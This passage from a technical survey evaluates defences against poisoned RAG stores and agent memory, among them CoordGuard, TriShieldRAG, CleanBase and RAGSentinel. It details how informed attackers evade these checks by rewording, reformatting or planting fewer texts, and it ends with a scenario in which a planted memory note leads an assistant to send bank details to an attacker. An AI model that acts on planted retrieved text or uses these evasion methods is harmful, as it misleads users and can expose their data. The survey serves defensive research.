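2. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system extracts the relevant pieces from the documents and answers from those.
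3. If every document scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches the web.
4. In all other cases, it combines the extracted pieces with web results.

On PopQA, a question-answering benchmark, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The grader's main advantage over cosine similarity comes from its training. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) explains that the negative examples came from actual search results and were quite similar to the question, so the grader had to learn to reject distractors as well as off-topic text.

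That training doesn't teach it to give a low score to the false facilities rule, which is on topic and answers the question. One high score is enough for step 2, so a convincing planted passage would also stop the system from searching for outside evidence. When the web search does run, it returns pages that anyone could have written.

Self-RAG (Asai and colleagues, 2024) has a model check its own output. As Amiraz and colleagues describe it, one component writes an answer using a passage and then measures whether the answer is faithful to that passage. The bookings passage should fail this check because it can't support an answer about refunds. The false rule should pass easily because it does support the answer "the facilities office". Giri and colleagues' factuality score has the same weakness. The predictions for both Corrective RAG and Self-RAG are based on how the systems work, not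 on measured results.

### Why one cutoff doesn't suit every system

The floor of 0.6 in the travel-refund example would be useless with some encoders. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared two encoders on large sets of user queries. With MiniLM, randomly paired queries had a mean cosine of about 0, and the median query had a cosine of 0.55 with its nearest neighbour. With gte-base, random pairs averaged between 0.69 and 0.76, so a floor of 0.6 would probably let nearly everything through, including the parking note.

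*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports similar differences on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. A cutoff of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the same rated pairs, depending on the encoder.

Tacheny's remedy is to translate each encoder's cosine s onto the human scale. The simplest version uses the curve

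g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))),

where a sets how steeply the curve rises and b shifts it left or right. Tacheny fitted both numbers for each encoder on 5,749 rated pairs. Before this step, the share of pairs accepted at 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73%. Afterwards it was between 80% and 85% for all six encoders.

Calibration makes it easier to choose a minimum score, but the calibrated score still doesn't show whether a passage can be trusted. The calibration curve always rises, so it keeps passages in the same order, and the false rule would still score above the true one. The calibrated values also no longer matched human ratings on two datasets where people had rated pairs under different instructions. An operator would therefore need examples rated for the kind of similarity that matters for the store.

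A cutoff that suits simple questions can be too strict for questions that need several documents. To answer "Who heads the office that approves travel refunds?", the assistant needs one passage that says the finance office approves them and another that names the head of finance. The second passage may not mention travel or refunds, so the cutoff could remove it as off-topic.

A detector's cutoff can fail on new text even when its score still separates planted text from harmless text. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that caught every planted text in a medical store. When they changed the length of those texts but kept the false claims, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of them at its original cutoff. Resetting the cutoff to flag 5% of harmless passages lowered the miss rate to 32.1%. Researchers who report only AUROC would not notice such a failure. Of the 21 published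 evaluations of poisoning defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate at the cutoff in use.

### What abstaining costs

A strict filter may leave the generator with too little evidence to answer correctly. In *CUE-R* (2026), removing evidence lowered GPT-5.2's share of correct answers on 100 HotpotQA questions from 69% to 48%.

If the system declined to answer whenever the remaining context was insufficient, it would lose many correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested in 2024 were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passages filled a gap in what it had learned. Without such a rule, however, models abstained too rarely when given any retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieval but only 18.6% with it.

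As a compromise, Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong. The operator then chooses how many questions the system should attempt. For Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, this raised accuracy on the HotpotQA questions the model answered by more than 10% at the strictest settings, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for that model on MuSiQue.

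Both signals can mislead when someone has planted text. A false rule can make the context sufficient, and Ren and colleagues found that poisoned context made models more confident in their answers. In the refund case, the combined score would then favour answering when the assistant should hold back.

### Why clean tests don't predict resistance to injection

Similarity scores reliably catch text on a different subject, such as the parking note, if the cutoff is fitted to the encoder. Catching distractors requires a model that reads the question and passage together, and even these models miss some. An operator can test both methods on ordinary questions, but can't infer much from the results about how well they catch planted text.

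In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested several RAG designs on 921 NQ questions, using GPT-5-mini throughout and planting one document per question for each attack. Three of the designs were about 92% accurate without an attack, so a test without planted documents would not have distinguished them. Under the stronger of two attacks, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer on 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A design that lets the model search a larger body of text with code did so on 24.4%.

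The parking note's low relevance score is informative because its author wasn't trying to match a question about refunds. An attacker writes text specifically to match the question, so a high score shows only that the attacker succeeded in matching it.

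## Does agreement among passages show reliability or coordination?

Many defences compare the retrieved passages with each other, but some treat agreement as a sign of reliability and others treat it as a sign of coordination. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. CleanBase and GuardRAG remove groups of very similar passages, because the similarity suggests that one attacker wrote them.

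Among the five travel-refund passages, the only two that closely agree are the true rule and its paraphrase, so trusting agreement gives the right answer. If the attacker plants two more versions of the false rule, and they replace the parking note and the planted instruction, three passages name the facilities office and two name finance. Trusting the larger group then gives the wrong answer, and suspecting it gives the right one.

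Unlike embedding-based defences that treat agreement as suspicious, *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes that the majority of passages are harmless. It estimates where that majority lies using the geometric median of the embeddings, a central point that a few outliers can't move far.

### From a tiny share of the store to most of the top five

Three planted passages would make up about one in every 900,000 passages in the NQ store, but they can fill three of the five places in a prompt. For each targeted NQ question, Li and colleagues had a language model write three short passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. They then ranked these passages together with the 50 best results of a keyword search. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of targeted questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

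Those rates are high partly because the planted passages bypassed the keyword search. When Li and colleagues put them in the store, where the search had to find them, the rates fell to 76.6% and 19.9%. But on questions where the search returned at least one planted passage, attack success was still 51.3%, compared with 57.6% in the main test.

Li and colleagues then tested the voting rules behind RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the generator. They also tested their own defence, CoordGuard, which removes a close group of relevant passages. The table shows attack success by the number of planted passages in the top five.

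| Planted passages retrieved | No defence | Voting | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.4% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Two | 54.3% | 51.9% | 6.7% |
| Three | 57.8% | 59.1% | 8.1% |

The voting figures come from the main test, where questions with more planted passages may also have been harder. For the other two columns, Li and colleagues kept the question and the genuine evidence the same and changed only the number of planted passages.

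Voting did badly even when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones three to two. Genuine passages often lack the answer or lead the model to different answers, so two matching planted answers can form the largest group. The generator was also weak, and only 32.8% of its answers were correct without an attack.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG gave identical results on every question because the test compared short answers by matching them instead of using an NLI model. The test therefore evaluates voting on short answers and doesn't show how well ReliabilityRAG's full system would perform.

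### Why the certificates still hold

These results are consistent with the proofs behind both systems, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Xiang and colleagues certify an answer only if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than the number of planted ones. With three planted passages in the top five, only two genuine ones remain, so no answer can be certified. With two planted passages, all three genuine ones would have to give the same answer.

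The main theorem of Shen and colleagues doesn't cover lists in which more than one in five passages are planted. Both guarantees depend on the share of planted text in the retrieved list, so they may not hold even when planted text is only a small share of the store.

Retrieving more passages can restore a majority of genuine ones. When Li and colleagues retrieved 20 passages, voting cut attack success from 51.7% to 20.5%. However, they still planted only three passages per question, and an attacker could plant more.

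### How CoordGuard chooses what to remove

CoordGuard looks for passages that are close both to each other and to the question. Let S_ij be the cosine similarity between passages i and j, and let s_i be the similarity between passage i and the question. The program first gives each pair the weight

W_ij = S_ij · min(s_i, s_j).

Taking the smaller relevance score prevents one highly relevant passage from creating a strong link to an irrelevant one. The program then compares each weight with those of the other pairs retrieved for the same question:

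Z_ij = (W_ij − median(W)) / (MAD(W) + ε).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the weights from their own median, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If Z_ij is above 1, the program links the two passages. Passages connected directly or through others form a group, and a group C needs at least two members. Its score is

Φ(C) = (mean similarity within C) × (mean similarity to the question) × ln(1 + |C|),

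where |C| is the number of passages in the group.

Suppose the three versions of the false facilities rule have a mean similarity of 0.92 to each other and 0.85 to the question. Their score is 0.92 × 0.85 × ln 4, or 1.08. If the figures for the true rule and its paraphrase are 0.88 and 0.80, the pair scores 0.88 × 0.80 × ln 3, or 0.77. CoordGuard removes the false group if no link joins it to the genuine pair. Such a link is a real risk because the two rules differ by only one word.

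CoordGuard has two modes. One always removes the highest-scoring group. The other, a gate, removes that group only if its score is unusually high compared with scores from harmless questions. In the example, a gate set at 0.9 would remove the false group. If there had been no attack, it would leave the genuine pair alone.

Without the gate, CoordGuard removes passages on 90% of harmless questions, largely because Z compares pairs within a single list. Five passages make ten pairs, and about half of these differ from the median by at least the MAD. If the differences are roughly symmetrical, two or three pairs will be far enough above the median to count as links, even when no passages have been planted.

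### What the protection costs

The table shows results on NQ. Attack success covers only questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted passage.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Voting | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| CoordGuard with a gate | 33.1% | 31.5% |
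| CoordGuard, always removing | 16.7% | 19.2% |

Always removing a group blocks the most attacks, but it usually does not recover the correct answer. Accuracy under attack rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%. Of the questions where the attack had originally succeeded, the generator answered 21.0% correctly, repeated the attacker's answer on 12.2% and gave a different wrong answer on 60.8%.

This mode would raise accuracy by about 4 percentage points on attacked questions and lower it by nearly 14 on the rest. An operator who cares only about correct answers would therefore benefit only if more than three quarters of questions were under attack. The mode makes more sense when the attacker's answer would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. The gate is easier to justify for everyday use because its small loss of accuracy on unattacked questions could be due to chance.

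In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard lowered accuracy on harmless NQ questions, it had removed a group of passages from the single source the answer depended on. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of these cases, so keeping one copy of each duplicated passage would not solve the problem. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, the same mode cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

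In one test, replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of previously successful attacks that ended in a correct answer from 21.0% to 40.2%. But the lower ranks contained no planted text for those questions because of how Li and colleagues had set up the attack. When they deliberately put planted passages among the replacements, the attack success rate was 75.9%.

The gate also often fails to distinguish attacked questions from harmless ones. Across seven encoders, the AUROC of CoordGuard's score ranged from 0.657 to 0.740. At one setting, the gate acted on about 10% of harmless questions and 51% of attacked ones. If one question in a thousand were under attack, that setting would produce nearly 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

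### What CoordGuard detects

CoordGuard works less well against a lone planted passage, and Li and colleagues' explanation is that one passage can't form a group. That can't be the whole explanation, because CoordGuard still cut attack success in that case from 48.4% to 21.3%. It probably often groups the planted passage with genuine ones on the same subject and removes them together.

Other tests suggest that CoordGuard detects closely related, relevant text more than agreement. Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing which passages to remove, removing the same number each time. Attack success was 46.9% with random removal and 13.8% with CoordGuard's score. It was 12.8% when they removed the group closest to the question, ignoring how similar the passages in it were to each other.

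In another test, each of the three planted passages gave a different wrong answer, yet CoordGuard still found a group for 94.4% of questions. In a third, the planted passages supported the same wrong answer with incompatible evidence. Without a defence, this raised attack success from 55.8% to 67.8%, but CoordGuard kept it at 14.4%. The group forms because the passages discuss the same subject, whether or not their claims agree. Genuine passages that answer the question well also discuss the same subject, which helps explain the loss of clean accuracy.

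Attack success against CoordGuard rose to 29.0% with a generator that produced less similar planted passages. It rose only from 18.0% to 21.9% when an attacker chose from several candidate texts to get a lower CoordGuard score. Rewording the passages made them easier to detect. None of these tests optimised an attack against the whole defended system.

### Where the other defences fail

Li and colleagues also tested SeCon-RAG and GRADA, which reranks passages by their connections to others, on a single run of the same attack. CoordGuard reduced attack success to 15.3% in that run. GRADA reduced it to 24.5% when it used only connections between passages, but only to 35.2% when it gave full weight to relevance to the question. Attackers write planted passages to be relevant to the question.

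SeCon-RAG did worse, with attack success at 40.7%. The version tested split the retrieved passages into two groups and kept the more consistent one, which was often the planted group. This is the most direct example of how a defence that trusts agreement can fail. But SeCon-RAG's original design also filters the store and looks for factual conflicts, so the result may not apply to the full system.

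TrustRAG's clustering stage treats groups of very similar passages as suspicious, and it cut attack success substantially with little loss of clean accuracy. Adding the model's own knowledge reduced attack success slightly further but lowered clean accuracy much more, probably because the small model often couldn't answer the question without the retrieved passages.

### Many passages from one source

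Honest publishers also produce passages that agree without being independent evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed an automated correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses whose information came from the same original source.

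Splitting one document into passages can give it extra weight. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words to four small open models either as one record or as four. When all the text came from one source, splitting it raised its influence on the model's choice by 10 to 33 percentage points. A RAG system that splits a long policy page into four passages could give that page more influence than a short page.

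The same problem occurs on a larger scale in news stories. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They also asked models to judge false claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reports instead of one, the share of false claims they accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4.

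Removing exact copies doesn't stop an attacker who rewords each planted passage. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, put six planted passages in the top ten, with two that supported the correct answer. The generator gave the attacker's answer on 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were near-identical and 22.8% when they were worded differently. A filter based on shared words caught every near-identical set but none of the varied ones. An embedding filter caught 98.6% of the varied sets at one cutoff, but also flagged 12.1% of harmless passage pairs on the same topic. At a stricter cutoff, it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless pairs but caught just 2.0% of the varied sets.

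Metales and colleagues had some success with a different signal, whether a later article adds new names, numbers or other specific details. This caught 91% of articles that phi4 had reworded, but only 17% of ordinary articles based on a shared source, because journalists tend to add their own details. It also can't identify two outlets that agree on a lie but write their stories separately.

### Why the text can't establish independence

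Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can always distinguish copies from independent confirmation by reading the reports alone. Suppose the finance and facilities offices are equally likely to approve refunds, and any one report names the correct office 70% of the time. Two reports both name finance. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that finance is correct is still 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

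0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845.

The two reports may be worded identically in both cases. A rule that uses only their text would then give the same probability each time, so it must be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the two cases. This proves that no text-only rule always works, but similarity can still be a useful clue when copied reports usually resemble each other.

In Bara's experiment, wording was a poor guide to whether estimates came from the same source. Bara had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from either one short memo or four separate ones, then attached explanations with similar or different wording to the estimates. The average number of groups found by an embedding filter changed by 1.43 when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of original sources changed from one to four. Bara used fixed templates to create the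 wording, so this was a stress test and doesn't show how often ordinary reports would mislead a filter.

Repeated readings of one document can add some information, because a second reader may notice what the first missed. But all the readings share any errors in the document, and readers based on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings of one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns about AI agents that share a model, a document store or a tool.

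### What independent evidence would need

Agreement among passages protects against planted text only if no single party could have written all of them. Two pages that every employee can edit fail this test, even if their wording and listed authors differ. A policy folder that only finance can edit and an approval log that only the payment software can write to would pass, if no single account controls both.

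Suppose an attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of gaining access to each of two sources. If these chances are independent, the chance of gaining access to both is one in 400. If one password opens both sources, the chance is still one in twenty, no matter how many of their passages agree.

Separate write access doesn't prevent honest errors from spreading. If someone configured the payment software from an outdated handbook, its log may repeat the handbook's mistake. An operator would also need to know where each source got its information. Bara points out that even complete records of known origins can't rule out a common source that nobody recorded.

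Some facts have only one legitimate source. If only the finance office can set the refund rule, ten other pages that repeat it are at best accurate copies, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original.

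## Do the checks hold against an attacker who knows them?

Researchers usually test a new check on attacks published before the check existed. The people who wrote those planted texts had no reason to avoid the feature the check looks for. A high detection rate therefore shows that the older attacks had the feature, but not that an attack needs it. If an attacker can drop the feature and still get the false facilities rule into the answer, the detection rate will fall once someone does so.

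Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how they worked. As Mohanty and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs by tailoring their attacks to what each method measured. Athalye and colleagues later examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven mainly hid the information that standard attacks use. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more. As a result, the standard is now to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can change strategy in response.

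### How much an informed attacker knows

Papers call such an attacker adaptive, but the word covers very different amounts of knowledge. An attacker may know only the rule, for example that CleanBase deletes groups of three or more similar documents. One who also has the encoder can compute a draft passage's score before planting it. One with access to the whole pipeline, including the generator and the other passages in the prompt, can also check whether the draft changes the answer.

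Operators can't count on keeping much about their checks secret. Researchers publish their detection rules and often their code, and many operators use free encoders that an attacker can also download. Outsiders would have a harder time getting the other passages in a private store, but employees would not.

An attacker may also be an insider who can edit an existing document instead of planting a new one. Mohanty and colleagues describe a separate study, RAGShield, of insiders who change a single number, such as raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. These edits barely changed the document's embedding, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.999.

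### TriShieldRAG and a reader of its specification

TriShieldRAG, the system that Mohanty and colleagues built, has three layers:

1. The Ingest Guard scores each document by itself for repetitive wording and for suspicious patterns, such as a copy of the targeted question. It blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.
2. The Retrieval Scorer gives each remaining passage a trust score, 0.45P + 0.35C + 0.20R, where P depends on the passage's source, C is its overlap in wording with the other retrieved passages, and R is its relevance to the question. It drops passages below 0.35.
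3. A panel of three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answers from the passages that are left. If the models don't agree enough, the program drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and accepts the result of a second vote.

Each layer was meant to catch planted texts that the others missed, so that a text would have to get past all three. The table shows attack success with five planted texts per question. The original attacker used PoisonedRAG's released texts unchanged, while the informed attacker had read the specification.

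| | NQ, original | NQ, informed | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

This was close to the weakest possible informed attack, because the attacker changed only the formatting around the false claims and never queried the retriever or any of the models. All 500 original texts for NQ had scored exactly 0.5, just enough for the Ingest Guard to block them, and that score came from a single indicator. Without that indicator, the texts scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and the Ingest Guard blocked none of them.

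TriShieldRAG showed no protective effect on either benchmark. The defended system did worse than the undefended one on NQ, but the difference on HotpotQA was within the noise, so the evidence that the defense did harm comes only from NQ.

### Why the remaining layers failed together

The Ingest Guard reads documents one at a time. The Retrieval Scorer and the panel both depend on the retrieved passages as a group, so an attacker who supplies enough of those passages misleads both.

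Planted texts that make the same claim share a lot of vocabulary. Once they account for enough of the words in the retrieved set, they overlap with the rest of the set more than the genuine passages do and start to score higher for consistency. Mohanty and colleagues measured this tipping point at 21% on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO, having first assumed it would be half of the passages. On NQ, one planted passage among five is already about at the tipping point. The NQ estimate seems stable, since two separate halves of the questions gave 20.9% and 21.9%.

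They also tried to predict the tipping point from how similar the passages were within each group, planted and genuine. For MS-MARCO they predicted a value below 21% but measured 56%, so the formula was wrong. Genuine passages in MS-MARCO are short web snippets full of shared stock phrases, so they overlap more than expected. An operator would have to measure the tipping point on their own store, which requires realistic planted texts.

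When the panel's models disagreed, the program dropped the least trusted passages, which by that point could be the genuine ones. The models then voted again with even less evidence against the false claim.

Mohanty and colleagues also fixed the number of planted passages directly, again using texts that evade the Ingest Guard.

| Planted passages among five | Attack success | Agreement among the three models |
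|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.94 |
| One | 13% | 0.92 |
| Two | 42% | 0.90 |
| Three | 60% | 0.84 |
| Four | 81% | 0.84 |
| Five | 99% | 0.96 |

Agreement falls as planted text is mixed in and rises again when only planted text is left, so the paper overstates the relationship when it describes agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement is almost as high when the system hardly ever gives the attacker's answer as when it nearly always does. A high value therefore shows that the passages are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true. Although three companies trained the models separately, the models' errors were not independent, because all three had read the same passages. On several questions, Claude answered correctly or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

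The 13% for a single planted passage is hard to interpret without a matching figure for an undefended system, because some of the resistance may come from the models rather than the defence. The defence also had an unrealistic advantage in every test, because the planted documents carried a source label that marked them as poisoned and lowered their trust score by 0.18 compared with ordinary documents. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who could label documents this way would already have solved the problem.

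TriShieldRAG provides less evidence about embeddings than its design suggests. Its consistency score counts shared words, and the Ingest Guard's detector for unusual embeddings never ran because the code didn't compute the store's centre. A better measure of consistency might tolerate more planted text, but two layers would still rely on the same passages, so they would tend to fail together and add little to each other.

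### What evasion costs the attacker

A check that an attacker can evade may still be useful if evading it weakens the attack. To get past CleanBase, for example, the attacker has to plant fewer texts per question or make them less alike. Planting fewer texts leaves more genuine evidence in the prompt, and varying them may make some less similar to the question.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against two informed attackers, both of whom varied how similar the planted texts were to one another. The first knew CleanBase's rule but not its settings or encoder, and the second knew everything. Averaged over six stores, the share of planted texts that CleanBase missed rose from 6% to 20% for the first attacker and from 34% to 96% for the second. The table shows attack success on the two question-answering stores with millions of passages.

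| | No defence, original texts | No defence, evasive texts | CleanBase, original texts | CleanBase, evasive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, without the encoder | 95% | 87% | 12% | 52% |
| HotpotQA, without the encoder | 93% | 94% | 6% | 23% |
| NQ, with the encoder | 90% | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| HotpotQA, with the encoder | 95% | 77% | 28% | 77% |

The results for original texts with CleanBase come from a separate run. The attack's success rate without a defense differed by up to seven points between the two runs, so small gaps between columns are weak evidence of a real difference.

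With no defence in place, evasion lowered the success rate of the attacker with the encoder from 90% to 60% on NQ. But the attacker without the encoder saw no such drop on HotpotQA, where success stayed at around 94%.

TriShieldRAG's test of an informed attacker shows a similar pattern. Changing the formatting lowered the attacker's success rate without a defense by 23 points on NQ but only 3 on HotpotQA, probably because PoisonedRAG's false claims on HotpotQA match the question well enough to reach the top five without the original formatting. The same applies to the false facilities rule, since a plain statement of who approves travel refunds already matches a question about who approves them.

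Geometry also allows planted texts to be close to the question while differing a lot from each other. With a CleanBase cutoff of 0.82, the similarity between two planted texts is guaranteed to exceed the cutoff only if each has a cosine above 0.95 with the question. In the travel-refund example, a planted text needs a cosine of only a little more than 0.82 with the question to outrank the true rule, and at that level two planted texts can have a cosine as low as about 0.34 with each other.

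An attacker can also choose not to evade. On NQ, the attacker with the encoder did better against CleanBase with the original texts (73%) than with the evasive ones (57%), because CleanBase already missed most of the originals. On HotpotQA, the evasive texts worked far better (77% against 28%). A cautious operator should therefore plan for the higher figure on each dataset, which is not much lower than the figure without a defence (90% on NQ and 95% on HotpotQA).

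Jin and colleagues conclude that CleanBase is robust, partly because average success for the attacker who had the encoder fell from 48.8% with original texts and no defence to 37.3% with evasive texts and CleanBase. But 10.1 of those 11.5 points came from the switch to evasive texts, and only 1.4 from CleanBase deleting documents. CleanBase did much more against the attacker without the encoder. Evasion lowered that attacker's average success from 52.7% to 46.8%, and deletion then lowered it to 20.0%. Jin and colleagues also say that stronger attacks may exist and that CleanBase has no provable guarantee.

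The checks' robustness therefore depends largely on whether the attacker has the encoder. These tests used the same encoder for retrieval and detection. An operator could use a different one for detection and keep the choice private, but CleanBase's detection rate varied so much between encoders that the private one might detect poorly.

The simpler way to evade CleanBase is to plant fewer texts, because CleanBase never flags a group of fewer than three. On FiQA, the store of financial texts, planting two texts instead of five lowered the attack's success rate with no defense from 42% to 29%, and adding CleanBase didn't lower it further.

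### When the remaining success is too high

Whether evading the checks lowers an attacker's success rate enough to protect the system depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs one particular answer is limited to the success rate for that question, but one who would be satisfied with any success can target many questions. Attacks on CleanBase without the encoder still succeeded 20% of the time on average. At that rate, targeting ten questions would give an 89% chance of at least one success if the outcomes were independent.

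Whether a check is good enough also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Cutting attack success from 94% to 23% is well worth doing for an assistant that only tells employees where to send a refund form, because someone will probably notice the mistake and correct it. If the same answer triggers a payment, 23% is far too high. A rule based on the text's origin suits that case better because it blocks the payment however convincing the text is.

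The argument that checks make attacks harder is strongest when a check measures something the attack needs, such as the planted text's influence on the answer, which Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter tries to estimate. It is weaker for checks that measure similarity among planted texts, which helps the attacker but isn't essential.

### RAGSentinel's certificate and informed tests

*RAGSentinel* presents a filter with a certificate and tests it against attackers who know how it works. The filter runs the question through an encoder, first alone and then with each retrieved passage, and records how much each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, since all the passages share a topic, and finds the geometric median of the remaining shifts. It treats passages far from both this centre and their nearest neighbours as suspicious. It then gives the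 generator the passages that fit best, up to half of those retrieved.

Under the theorem, every passage the generator gets is harmless if planted passages are a minority, the harmless ones produce similar shifts, and each planted one is clearly separated from all the harmless ones. Unlike RobustRAG's certificate, this guarantee doesn't hold whatever the attacker writes, because the attacker's wording affects whether the separation exists. The paper explicitly states that false documents won't necessarily be separated in this way.

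One of the conditions is also very hard to meet. Let k be the number of retrieved passages, k′ the number of planted ones and Δ the largest distance between the shifts of two harmless passages. After the program has subtracted the average, the mean of the harmless shifts must have a length greater than

kΔ / (k − 2k′).

With one planted passage among ten, RAGSentinel's proof requires the mean of the harmless passages to have a length greater than 1.25Δ, where Δ is the distance between the two least similar harmless passages. But subtracting the average of all ten passages leaves that mean with a length of only a tenth of the distance between the planted passage and the centre of the harmless group. The planted passage must therefore be more than 12.5Δ from that centre. Ordinary search results are rarely similar enough to each other for this to hold, so the experiments are better evidence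 for RAGSentinel than the proof is.

Those experiments tested three existing attacks on three small models and three benchmarks. With one planted passage among ten, the attack success rate never exceeded 11%, compared with 24% to 65% for the undefended system. With five planted passages, which breaks the assumption that most passages are harmless, accuracy on NQ fell to 31%.

Each of the three informed attacks targeted a different part of the filter. One tried to make the planted passage look close to the centre, one kept the size of the passage's shift within the normal range, and one tried to hide the passage's effect from the parts of the internal state that the filter examines. On HotpotQA, attack success rose from 8% to at most 11%.

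The paper describes these attackers as having full knowledge of the pipeline, but they had no access to the encoder or to the shifts it produced. They are closer to the CleanBase attacker who knew only the rule. CleanBase missed a fifth of that attacker's planted texts, and nearly all of them when the attacker also had access to the encoder. RAGSentinel's default encoder, BGE-M3, is free to download, so an attacker who guesses that the operator uses it can get a copy. The paper lists an attacker who can query the encoder as an open problem.

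RAGSentinel also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, probably in part because RAGSentinel always discards at least half of the passages. On NQ with one PoisonedRAG text, the same model gave the attacker's answer less often with RAGSentinel than with TrustRAG (3% of questions versus 9%), but it also gave the correct answer less often (68% versus 80%).

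### Seven defences in a common benchmark

Researchers who introduce a defence choose which attacks to test it against, so an independent comparison is useful. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against thirteen existing attacks. Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure worked against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, but did little against attacks that plant a specific answer. Methods that try to detect planted text had a negligible effect on most attacks. Combining detection with other measures worked best, but was still only partly effective.

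The attacks weren't tailored to these defences, so an informed attacker would presumably have done at least as well. The benchmark predates CleanBase, RAGSentinel and TriShieldRAG, so its results don't apply to them directly. Published defences against injected instructions have a similar record. According to Jin and colleagues, Jia and colleagues found in a 2025 evaluation that models fine-tuned to resist injection remain vulnerable to strong attacks.

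The correct texts that Zhang and colleagues added to the store were less effective against some attacks than against PoisonedRAG. One such attack, CorruptRAG-AK, refines each planted text to work without support from others. Even after the largest addition of correct texts, it succeeded 20% of the time on NQ, down from 88%, and 44% of the time on MS-MARCO.

### What a credible test needs

A test should give the attacker at least the rule and the encoder, and report attack success for both the original and the evasive texts, because the attacker will use whichever works better. It should also confirm that the evasive texts evade the check, because otherwise a failed attempt at evasion can look like a robust defence. Mohanty and colleagues scored every text with the Ingest Guard before measuring attack success and would have stopped the run if any had been blocked.

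Tests should vary the number of planted passages from one to a majority. A single passage defeats CleanBase by definition, while RAGSentinel does well against one but fails against five. You can't tell from an attack's name alone whether a test covered the single-passage case. CorruptRAG normally plants one text per question, which would limit the retrieval score (F1) to 0.33 when five passages are retrieved. Zhang and colleagues report 0.95 for CorruptRAG-AK on NQ, so if their retriever returned the usual five passages, they must have planted several.

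Figures for attack success should be reported alongside each defence's effect on ordinary use. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, average attack success was about 9% or 10% with each of CleanBase, TrustRAG and PromptGuard, but the three differed in their effect on ordinary questions. The retriever found a relevant document for 66.0% of these questions without a defence, 65.7% with CleanBase, 60.3% with PromptGuard and 55.4% with TrustRAG. Defences can also slow answers, which took 8.4 seconds on their hardware without a defence, 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG and 162.9 seconds with ReliabilityRAG.

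The least common requirement is held-out authorship, which means that the planted texts come from a writer the check's designers never worked with, and the harmless texts come from that same writer. In many tests, one language model writes all the planted passages from one prompt, while the harmless ones come from Wikipedia or the web, so a check can score well by telling the two kinds of writer apart. CoordGuard's results were weaker with a different generator, which shows that the choice of writer matters. It will matter more in company document stores, where employees increasingly use language models to draft honest documents.

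Tests also need enough questions to give stable results. In a ten-question pilot by Mohanty and colleagues, three runs on identical inputs gave attack success rates of 40%, 40% and 70%. With a hundred questions, repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points.

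## Is stored agent memory harder to verify than documents?

Most of the tests so far used documents that somebody else wrote, which often have an owner, a date and other pages on the same subject. Suppose instead that the office assistant reads an e-mail claiming that Priya, who handles travel refunds, has a new address, and saves that address in a one-line note. Six weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to send Priya a refund form containing bank details, and it retrieves the note and sends the form to that address.

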